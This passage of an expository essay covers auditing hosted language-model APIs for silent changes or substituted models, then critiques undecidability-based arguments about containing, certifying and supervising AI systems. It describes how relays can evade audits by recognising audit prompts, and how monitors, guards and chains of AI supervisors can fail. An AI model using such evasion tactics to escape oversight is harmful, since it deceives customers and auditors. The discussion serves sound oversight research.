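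Repeating the test produces more false alarms. Thirty independent tests, each with a 4 per cent false-alarm rate, have a 71 per cent chance of raising at least one. The Bonferroni correction is a simple remedy that divides the acceptable overall rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 30 tests below 5 per cent, each test's rate must be at most 0.17 per cent, which raises the threshold from 15 to 23. The correction also works when the tests are not independent, as when they all use the same baseline. However, the chance of detecting a fall from 60 to 40 per cent drops from 79 to 36 per cent, so the auditor has to collect more answers or test less often.

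### Comparing longer answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats auditing a hosted model as a two-sample test of this kind. The test is meant to work for answers of several sentences, which rarely repeat word for word even when the model stays the same, so it compares two answers position by position and counts the places where both have the same token (a word or part of a word).

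If the model has not changed, an old answer should resemble a new one about as much as two old answers or two new ones resemble each other. The test adds the average similarity among old answers to the average among new ones, then subtracts twice the average similarity between old and new. The result should be close to zero if nothing has changed. To find out how large it could be by chance, the auditor can run a permutation test, which means repeatedly mixing all the answers, splitting them at random into two groups and recomputing the result.

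Gao and colleagues tested the method on models with known alterations, including quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits, and hiding a watermark in the text. They used 25 prompts, each asking for the continuation of a Wikipedia passage, and collected ten answers to each prompt. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the test's median power, or probability of detecting an alteration, was 77.4 per cent. The test was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. It detected further training on computer code more than half the time, although none of the prompts involved code. An auditor's prompts therefore don't always have to match the subject of the change.

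Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could run the models themselves to get a baseline. Eleven services gave answers that matched neither the 32-bit nor the 16-bit version. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

### Detecting a substituted model

A provider can save money by secretly replacing the model a customer has paid for with a cheaper one. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that tests based only on text can easily miss this. They trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of four models from those of their quantised versions, and accuracy stayed close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Model Equality Testing detected quantised versions of smaller models less than 20 per cent of the time, and its detection rate was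 often close to the 5 per cent expected from false alarms alone. Asking a model what it is was also unreliable, because the answers named at most the model's family and developer, and a hidden instruction could usually make a model claim to be another one.

Replacing one model with an entirely different one is easier to detect. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, studied relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. Their test uses five prompts that ask the model to pick an option, such as a number or a colour, from a short list. Models differ in how often they pick each option, so these frequencies can distinguish them. The auditor collects 50 answers to each prompt and compares them with 1,000 stored answers from a trusted source.

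Each prompt gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing has changed. The test combines the five p-values, giving most weight to the smallest, so one revealing prompt is enough to raise an alarm. For example, if one prompt gives 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.005.

Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ways of replacing one of 16 models with another. For four advertised models, they also reported the audit's accuracy, averaged over the 16 models that could be answering. It was above 99.5 per cent for each of the four. The advertised model is the one answering in only one of the 16 cases, so this average is compatible with a false-alarm rate of nearly 8 per cent. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, and collecting the trusted answers cost at most a dollar per model.

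A relay can make substitution harder to detect by sending only some requests to the cheaper model. Suppose the advertised model chooses the number 7 in 60 per cent of its answers, the cheaper one in 20 per cent, and the relay in 50 per cent. If nothing else differs, the relay is sending a quarter of the requests to the cheaper model, because 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 50. Miao and colleagues estimate this share from all the prompts together, and in simulations the estimates became more accurate with more answers. But the estimate covers only the requests in the audit. A relay that recognises audit requests can send them all to the advertised model and use the cheaper one for everybody else.

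### Token probabilities

Before choosing a token, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Some providers return the highest of these probabilities along with the answer, which gives an auditor much more information than the answer alone. If the probability of "pay" falls from 60 to 59 per cent, an auditor would need tens of thousands of answers to detect the change, but a few returned probabilities may be enough.

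Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a test on this. It sends the letter "x" several times on each date and asks for one token in reply. The returned probabilities vary slightly even when the model stays the same, partly because providers batch different customers' requests together. The test therefore averages each token's log probability on each date, measures how much the averages differ between dates, and uses a permutation test to judge whether chance could explain the difference.

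To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small models by training them further, deleting weights or adding random noise. They scored how well each method separated altered models from unaltered ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Token probabilities scored 0.915, a test based on algebra questions scored 0.878 and Model Equality Testing scored 0.670. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with token probabilities, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with Model Equality Testing.

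The method works only if the provider returns probabilities. On OpenRouter, a large gateway to hosted models, 23 per cent of the working services did. A provider can also refuse requests for very short answers. In September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own service.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 services every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. To limit false alarms, they counted only differences at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average for that service. They contacted four of the providers, but two did not reply and two declined to give details. Without confirmation, the researchers could not tell how many of the 37 suspected changes were real.

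### What a detected change means

In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. As Chauvin and colleagues note, the two versions were explicitly different, so the changes were not silent. One test asked whether a number was prime. In the first draft of the study, correct answers fell from 97.6 per cent in March to 2.4 per cent in June, and many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become much worse at mathematics.

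Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all the numbers in the test were prime. On such a test, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100 per cent and one that always answers "not prime" scores zero, although neither can tell primes from other numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried numbers that were not prime, the March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime and the June version almost none. The behaviour had changed greatly, but the original test could not show that the model had lost an ability.

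Chen and colleagues later used equal numbers of primes and non-primes, and accuracy fell from 84 to 51 per cent. This indicates a decline on these questions, though a far smaller one than in their earlier test. The June score was about what a model would get by always giving the same answer.

The study also found that the share of GPT-4's code answers that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. These marks would have broken a program that ran the answers automatically, but a person copying the code could have left them out.

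A two-sample test would have correctly raised an alarm in both cases, but it shows only that the answers have changed. To judge whether they have become worse, an auditor also needs to know which answers are right and to include questions that reveal a model's preference for one answer. When Gao and colleagues compared services on programming tasks, larger differences in the text correlated only moderately with larger differences in accuracy. Some services gave very different answers that were nearly all wrong.

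### When an audit expires

Companies and regulators sometimes rely on an audit for months after it was done. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested whether an audit's results still held after a year. Facchini asked hosted models whether to invest in a startup, and how much, while varying the founder's name and university. The audit was run in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in total.

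Facchini distinguishes two ways the answers can change. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model but changes how it runs, for example by altering safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model. A customer may use the same model name in either case.

Only one of the four models from 2025, a dated version of GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name a year later. Facchini sent it identical prompts. Its preference for founders from elite universities had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the amount invested. A joint test of nine effects, including those of gender and origin, found a difference between the two years (p = 0.005). But when the analysis treated the 36 founder names as its units and corrected for testing nine effects, no single effect had changed significantly.

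This is evidence that the overall pattern changed, but it doesn't establish which effect changed or why. The answers cannot distinguish version drift from a silent replacement, and the 2025 data did not record which model answered. Facchini also repeated each model's test only once, after five weeks, so the normal variation between runs is uncertain.

An audit records a model's answers on a particular date, so an old result cannot show whether the model has changed since. The model's new answers may not reveal the change either. In October 2026 Google redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and disclosed this in its changelog but not in the model's responses. Facchini found that providers promised between zero and six months' notice before retiring a model. In the two cases where the promise could be checked, they gave three months instead of six. No contract that Facchini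 examined guaranteed that a model would stay the same.

Some findings may still hold after a model is replaced. Every model in the study preferred founders from elite universities on every date, but the size and form of the preference varied. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded these founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. Among founders who received funding, the gap in the amount between the two groups fell from about 30,000 to 9,000 euros. An auditor who rechecked only these amounts would have concluded that the preference had shrunk.

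Facchini recommends recording the model version with every response and repeating an audit when the provider changes the model, rather than at fixed intervals. For most product drift, auditors can use announcements to decide when to repeat an audit, but version drift often has no announced date, so they need regular sampling to detect it.

### Runs that leave the same record

The tests so far compare a model's answers with earlier answers or with those of a trusted copy. It is harder to show that a system still pursues the goal its owners authorised. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls a departure from that goal "goal drift" and argues that a record of the system's activity cannot always rule it out.

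Their argument assumes that two possible runs leave exactly the same record, although only one involves drift, and that the monitor's verdict depends only on the record. The monitor must then give both runs the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them.

In a payments version of their example, an agent has to pay a supplier and sends the money to "supplier-7", a label that an outside directory translates into an account number. In one run the directory gives the supplier's account, and in the other somebody else's. The agent receives the same instructions, performs the same calculations and gets the same confirmation from the bank in both runs. A monitor that reads all of this cannot tell the two runs apart, even with a faster computer or a second monitor reading the same record.

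The monitor fails because it does not observe a relevant fact, so the argument doesn't depend on undecidability. The section on enforcement distinguished this kind of failure from being unable to compute the answer. The company can solve the problem by giving the monitor verified information about who owns the account.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the first premise has to be established for each system, since it does not follow merely from people outside the system setting its goal. Their record includes everything the system can read, even its own internal states, so two runs with the same record can differ only in the world outside. The argument therefore does not show that a changed goal inside a model is undetectable. Many people would blame the misdirected payment on the directory rather than on a change in the agent's goal. Li and colleagues count it as drift because they define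 the agent's goal partly by what its labels refer to.

An outside auditor sees much less than this full record, so the first premise is easier to satisfy. For example, a provider might add an instruction that affects only invoices from one company. If no audit prompt mentions that company, the model's answers to the audit can be the same as before, in which case no analysis of them will reveal the instruction.

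The result rules out only monitors that are right about every possible run. Li and colleagues allow for detectors that look for departures from a baseline and have error rates measured under stated conditions. Reliable outside information about a sample of runs can also support a statistical guarantee. For example, the company could choose 300 payments at random and phone each supplier to confirm that the money arrived in the right account. If all 300 are correct, the 3/n rule from the section on testing gives an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the share of misdirected payments.

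### Responding to alarms and silence

After an alarm, the auditor should first collect a new sample. If it shows the same difference, chance is a less likely explanation, although an unrepresentative baseline would mislead both tests. The auditor should also check that the prompts, the settings and the code that sorts answers have not changed. Facchini could rule out a change in the prompts because the original files still existed. A relay that supplies the model may have changed the settings or added a hidden instruction. Miao and colleagues found that such changes can cause an alarm even when the model is the right one.

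If the difference persists, the company should ask the provider about it and repeat any evaluation it relies on. For the invoice model, this means retesting it on invoices for which staff have already established the right decision. Until the retest is done, staff can decide the doubtful invoices themselves. The counter that enforces the 500-dollar limit does not need retesting, because it works whatever the model recommends.

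When no alarm occurs, the auditor can conclude only that the test found no change large enough to detect reliably. The test with 100 answers misses a fall from 60 to 55 per cent about nine times out of ten, so the absence of an alarm is very weak evidence against such a fall. To support a claim of stability, the auditor has to decide how large a change would matter and test whether the data exclude a change of that size. Facchini did this for GPT-4.1. The data excluded a change of 0.2 standard deviations for five of the nine effects and a change of 0.1 for none of them. The analysis by founder name did not establish either that the other four effects had changed or that they had stayed within 0.2.

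A test that raises no alarm also gives evidence only about the prompts it used. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used Model Equality Testing on three unofficial resellers, warns that passing the test does not certify that a reseller is supplying the right model. An auditor can make the test harder to recognise by taking test prompts from the company's ordinary work and mixing them with real requests.

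## Arguments from undecidability about AI systems

Several authors have argued from Rice's theorem, or directly from the halting problem, that nobody can guarantee the safety of advanced AI. Their arguments hold only if the AI systems meet the theorem's conditions and making them safe requires what the theorem rules out.

### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, consider a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human. In outline, they argue as follows:

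1. Such a machine will include a program that can run every possible program, on input that may be as complex as the state of the world.
2. To contain the machine strictly, one has to work out in advance whether what it runs will harm humans.
3. No algorithm can work this out for every program.
4. Total containment is therefore impossible.

The claim about algorithms is correct if "harm" means some definite event. The proof uses the program R from the first section, with a known harmful action in place of the overpayment.

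The theorem supports neither of the claims the Max Planck Society made when it announced the result. The Society titled its announcement *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines* and added that we may not even know when such machines have arrived, because deciding whether a machine is more intelligent than humans is a problem of the same kind. No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it plays chess better than any human, but people easily found out that some programs do.

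CSER replied that engineers study particular programs and could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but people choose what to do for reasons, and we don't call them unpredictable in principle.

This reply is weaker for a program U that takes the text of any program as input and runs it. Although U is a single program, no algorithm can tell, for every input, whether U will overpay, because the input may be the text of R. Many AI agents run code that users give them or that they write themselves, so apart from their finite memory they come close to the machine Alfonseca and colleagues describe.

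The argument fails at the second step, because containment doesn't always require prediction. If every payment U makes has to pass through the counter from the section on enforcement, U can run any program and still not pay out more than 500 dollars in a day. The same approach works for any harmful action that a gate can recognise and stop. It doesn't work for harm to humans in general, because a harmful plan may consist entirely of ordinary-looking messages. CSER also grants that AI systems may be unpredictable in practice, and calls the unintended consequences of complex programs a great potential source of risk.

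### Building systems from proven parts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues start from the same theorem in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) but reach a more hopeful conclusion. A revised version of the preprint later appeared in *Scientific Reports*. They assume that someone has already written a "judge", a computable function that decides from an input and the AI's output whether the output is acceptable. They call an AI system aligned if the judge approves its output on every input. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can determine this for every AI system.

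Melo and colleagues therefore propose to build alignment in from the start. Developers would begin with a few components proved to be aligned and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment. They could then build an unlimited number of systems that are also proved to be aligned.

The hard part is finding such ways of combining components. The preprint's examples concern simpler properties. A network made of finitely many layers always finishes if each layer does, and a final step can force a number to lie between 0 and 1. Many rules can be broken by a combination even when each component follows them. For example, two components that each pay at most 500 dollars a day can together pay 1,000.

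The proposal also requires every system to halt. A language model writes one token at a time and might never produce the token that ends its answer, so developers cut it off after a fixed number of steps. An agent that calls the model in a loop needs a second limit. Melo and colleagues write that once halting is guaranteed, alignment and other properties become decidable.

This is true only with a further condition. The section on code changes described a program that takes a number n as input and runs a machine M for n steps. That program always halts. Suppose it overpays whenever M halts within those n steps. Then it stays within the payment limit on every input exactly when M never halts, and no algorithm can decide whether that is so for every M. Limiting the length of the input would make the question decidable. So would a fixed cap on the total number of steps, because the program could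 then read only a limited amount of input.

If inputs are L bits long, a tester can run the system on all 2^L of them. Melo and colleagues call this intractable in general and suggest 2^80 cases as a reasonable amount of checking. That many would take two weeks on a billion computers, each checking a billion cases a second. A prompt of 100 characters, at 8 bits each, allows 2^800 cases.

They also answer the objection that real computers have finite memory, so nothing about them is undecidable. They say that checking one computer would require a much bigger one, and checking that one would require one bigger still. But the checker needs only about twice the memory, because to run a program with m bits of memory for 2^m steps, it has to store those m bits and a counter of about the same size. The time required is what becomes impractical. The series of checkers can also stop early, because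 a small proof checker can verify proofs about systems far larger than itself.

Melo and colleagues' most practical suggestion is to run the judge on every output and replace any output it rejects with a harmless default. This works for any system that halts, even if nobody understands how the system works, but it guarantees only what the judge checks. For example, a judge that checks each payment separately will approve two payments of 300 dollars on the same day, even if their total exceeds a daily limit. They acknowledge that the main difficulty in practice is writing the judge.

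### Certificates for open-ended inputs

In the preprint *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) claims that alignment cannot be formally certified when a system may receive unlimited kinds of input. Agarwal derives a trilemma from two theorems: no verification procedure can be sound, complete and fast at once, where "fast" means that its running time grows at most polynomially with the system's size.

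For systems that can carry out any computation, alignment is undecidable by Rice's theorem. Agarwal concedes that deployed language models are not such systems, because they have a fixed context window (a limit on how much text they can take in) and finite numerical precision. For simple feedforward networks, exact verification is known to be NP-hard in the worst case, so no fast method is right about all of them unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

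The argument for the other theorem is weaker because it holds only for a tester who sees just the system's answers. Agarwal reasons that a fast verifier can examine only finitely many inputs, and that two systems can agree on any finite set of inputs even though only one is aligned, so a sound verifier has to reject both. The section on testing showed this problem with a program that overpays on every untested file. But Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, so it can read the code instead of trying inputs one by one. The interval analyser proved that the rewritten payment program keeps to the limit for every possible amount, and it did so without running the program.

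Agarwal's own example shows the gap. Each system in it has a threshold θ between 0 and 1, and returns 1 for inputs above θ and 0 for the rest. A system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A tester who avoids inputs between 0.04 and 0.06 can't distinguish a system with θ = 0.04 from one with θ = 0.06. A verifier that can read θ can check alignment with one comparison. Even a tester who can't read θ can try the input 0.05. If the system returns 1, θ is below 0.05, so this one test identifies every aligned system except one with θ = 0.05.

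The preprint's argument that the two barriers are independent has the same problem. Agarwal supposes that P = NP, which would allow a fast and exact verifier for feedforward networks, and then applies the theorem about finite inputs to conclude that this verifier would be incomplete, even though an exact verifier can't be incomplete.

An experiment in the preprint also gives weaker support than Agarwal suggests. Agarwal trained a small network with two inputs to return at least 0.5 whenever both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1, and used interval analysis to try to prove that it does. The analysis succeeded for regions covering up to 49 per cent of that square and was inconclusive for regions of 64 per cent or more. Even the smallest region contains infinitely many points, so a finite computation had certified infinitely many inputs. The network was also right at only 95 per cent of a grid of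 test points, so it may break the rule somewhere in the square. If it does, no sound method should certify the whole square.

Agarwal's results show that if P ≠ NP, no fast procedure gives the right answer for every network. This is narrower than Agarwal's conclusion that full certification is not possible, since a particular network may still be certified by a proof. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), a later preprint that relies on these results, accepts that they don't make every restricted system or property hard to verify.

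### Systems that modify themselves

A proof about one version of a program doesn't cover the next. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that this problem has no general solution for AI systems that rewrite themselves.

In this argument, self-modification is a computable rule that turns each program into its successor, and the question is whether a program's status as safe or unsafe stays the same after one update. If the successor's behaviour depends only on the present program's behaviour, keeping the same status is itself a semantic property. Rice's theorem then makes this property undecidable if some programs have it and others do not.

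Training doesn't meet the condition on updates, because two networks can compute the same function with different weights, and the same training step may then change them in different ways. The theorem as stated also requires that a program that does nothing count as unsafe, so it doesn't cover a rule such as "never pays more than 500 dollars in a day". That restriction is easy to remove, because the proof needs only an update that changes the status of some behaviours but not others.

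Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that even if we know the present program is safe, no algorithm can decide whether its successor will be. On this view, we can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and which is therefore no longer general.

This doesn't follow, and an example in the preprint contradicts it. In that example, a program counts as safe if it returns an answer for every number it receives, and the update removes every answer except the one for 0. The updated program is never safe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. Whether the update changed the program's status is undecidable, but only because we may not know whether the original program was safe, and the conclusion assumes that we do.

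A similar claim is true, though. If a program can install any program as its successor, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the successor will overpay, because the first program could make no payments itself and then install R. The company can still refuse any successor that comes without a proof that it won't overpay, or keep the payment counter where the program can't alter it. With the counter in place, the limit holds through any number of modifications, and the program can change in every other respect.

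The preprint applies the same reasoning to chains of supervision, in which a second AI checks the first, a third checks the second, and so on. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor weaker than the system it watches will miss some violations, while one that is strong enough is itself a self-modifying general AI whose reliability nobody can verify. On this argument, each added supervisor has the same problem.

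But a supervisor doesn't have to be as powerful as what it supervises. The payment counter enforces its rule on programs of any complexity. The argument also assumes that every supervisor keeps modifying itself, and the company can leave its supervisor unchanged.

Gumbau Mezquita grants that we can check any one finite system in principle, but wants a guarantee that covers every finite hardware configuration, so Melo and colleagues' restriction to finite systems isn't enough either. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the statements of first-order logic that hold in every finite structure. His theorem matters here only if hardware size has no upper limit. A developer who sets a limit has finitely many configurations to consider, though far too many to check one at a time.

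Two of the preprint's warnings apply to ordinary practice. If a system changes between rounds of testing, it can pass every round and still fail on inputs just outside the current test set, even if the set keeps growing. And if a new version starts work before its check is complete, it acts for a while without a verdict, which the company can prevent by making the new version wait.

### When a perfect filter exists

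Developers often put a filter between a language model and its users to block forbidden answers. A November 2026 preprint by Amer and colleagues establishes when such a filter, which they call a guard, can be exact. The guard receives the user's prompt and the model's answer and must decide in finite time whether to block the answer. A policy is a set of forbidden texts. If every finite text is a possible answer to some prompt, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

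If an algorithm decides which texts are forbidden, the guard can run it. Conversely, suppose we have an exact guard and want to know whether some text w is forbidden. The guard is guaranteed to be correct only on answers that the model can give to a given prompt, so we first need a prompt that can produce w. We run the model on each combination of prompt and random choices in turn until it returns w. The search must end because the model can emit every text. We then give the guard that prompt and w, and its verdict is correct. This method works for every text, so the policy is decidable.

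A policy that bans a list of phrases is decidable, so an exact guard for it exists. A policy against scripts that would ever overpay is not. Nor is one that forbids exactly the false statements of arithmetic, where no method can confirm all the false ones or all the true ones. (For statements that use addition but not multiplication, an algorithm can decide.)

The theorem also limits guards that make random choices and models that work without a guard. If a policy is undecidable, a randomized guard gives the wrong verdict on some answer with probability at least one half. A model built to emit only true statements of arithmetic, without a guard, must leave out infinitely many true ones.

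Amer and colleagues also consider messages that lead their reader to do harm. Recognising these messages is undecidable if the reader executes exactly any program it receives and has unlimited time and memory. No person does this, and Amer and colleagues state that their result is not a theorem about persuasion.

Real models can't produce every text, because their answers have a maximum length. The number of possible answers is therefore finite, and an exact guard exists, even if it is only a complete list of the forbidden answers. This helps little in practice, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 answers of 1,000 tokens, and for an undecidable policy no algorithm can take any given maximum length and produce the right guard for it. But the theorem doesn't show that a particular model has no good guard, or that such a guard would take a lot of computation.

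The theorem also sets no minimum for a guard's average error. Whatever the probabilities of the model's answers, some finite set of texts accounts for more than, say, 99.9 per cent of the total probability. A guard that passes the permitted texts in this set and blocks everything else never lets a forbidden answer through, and it wrongly blocks a permitted one less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Such a guard exists for every policy, although no single algorithm can construct it for every finite set.

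*The Alignment Trap* (2025), a preprint, offers five proofs that alignment is impossible and calls them together an "airtight case". It claims that, under general conditions, an impossibility result for perfect safety also holds when we tolerate a small error. Those conditions can't cover guards judged by their average error, because an undecidable policy has no exact guard but has sound guards with as small an average error as we like.

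Amer and colleagues treat deliberate attacks on the guard separately. Suppose one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker, half of the attacks obtain a forbidden answer, and each success costs 10,000 dollars. The expected loss is at least 0.001 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 5 dollars per use, however well the guard handles ordinary users. The calculation is the same for a decidable policy with an imperfect guard, so the danger from attackers doesn't depend on undecidability.

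### Judging a program that nobody wrote

Much of the case against these arguments is that a developer has to judge only one program, not all programs. This may help very little when the program is a system produced by training.

The team that verified the seL4 kernel wrote it with the proof in mind. Training adjusts a model's weights, often billions of them, until its outputs score well, and nobody arranges the weights to make a proof easy. Verifiers for neural networks have mostly handled networks far smaller than today's language models. Developers also have to judge models that don't exist yet, so they need a method that works on unfamiliar programs. This is closer to the situation Rice's theorem describes than to the proof of a single kernel.

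*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a preprint, argues that most AI research has to show what a system can do, whereas alignment research has to show that hazardous behaviour is absent, including behaviour that appears only under conditions nobody tested. By that standard, the 0.1 per cent of benchmark cases that a system fails matter more than its score of 99.9 per cent.

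Training can make a check less reliable. If developers keep retraining a model until it passes, they select for models that pass, including any that should have failed. This starts to resemble an author submitting programs until one gets past the checker.

The fact that the model is only one program is little comfort, because even if a proof about it exists, nobody knows how to find it. Undecidability is not the cause of this problem. Real computers have finite memory, so every precise question about how a model responds to its inputs is decidable in principle, yet the developer's difficulties remain.

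One obstacle to verifying AI systems is the amount of computation required. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a 2026 result by Bergsträßer and colleagues about a simplified kind of transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Verifying even simple properties of these networks is EXPSPACE-complete, which means an algorithm can always do it, but in the worst case the memory it needs grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

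Suppose a company had a machine that instantly and correctly answered every precise question about a program's behaviour. The company could use it to find out whether a model would ever pay more than 500 dollars in a day. To find out whether the model would treat customers fairly, somebody would first have to define fair treatment precisely. If the definition left something out, the machine would correctly answer whether the model met the definition, but not whether it treated customers fairly.

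The company would also have to know what inputs the model will receive. The machine might report that the model overpays when it receives a certain sequence of messages, but not whether anybody will send them. And some harm depends on facts outside the program, such as who owns the account behind "supplier-7", and no analysis of the model alone can reveal those facts.
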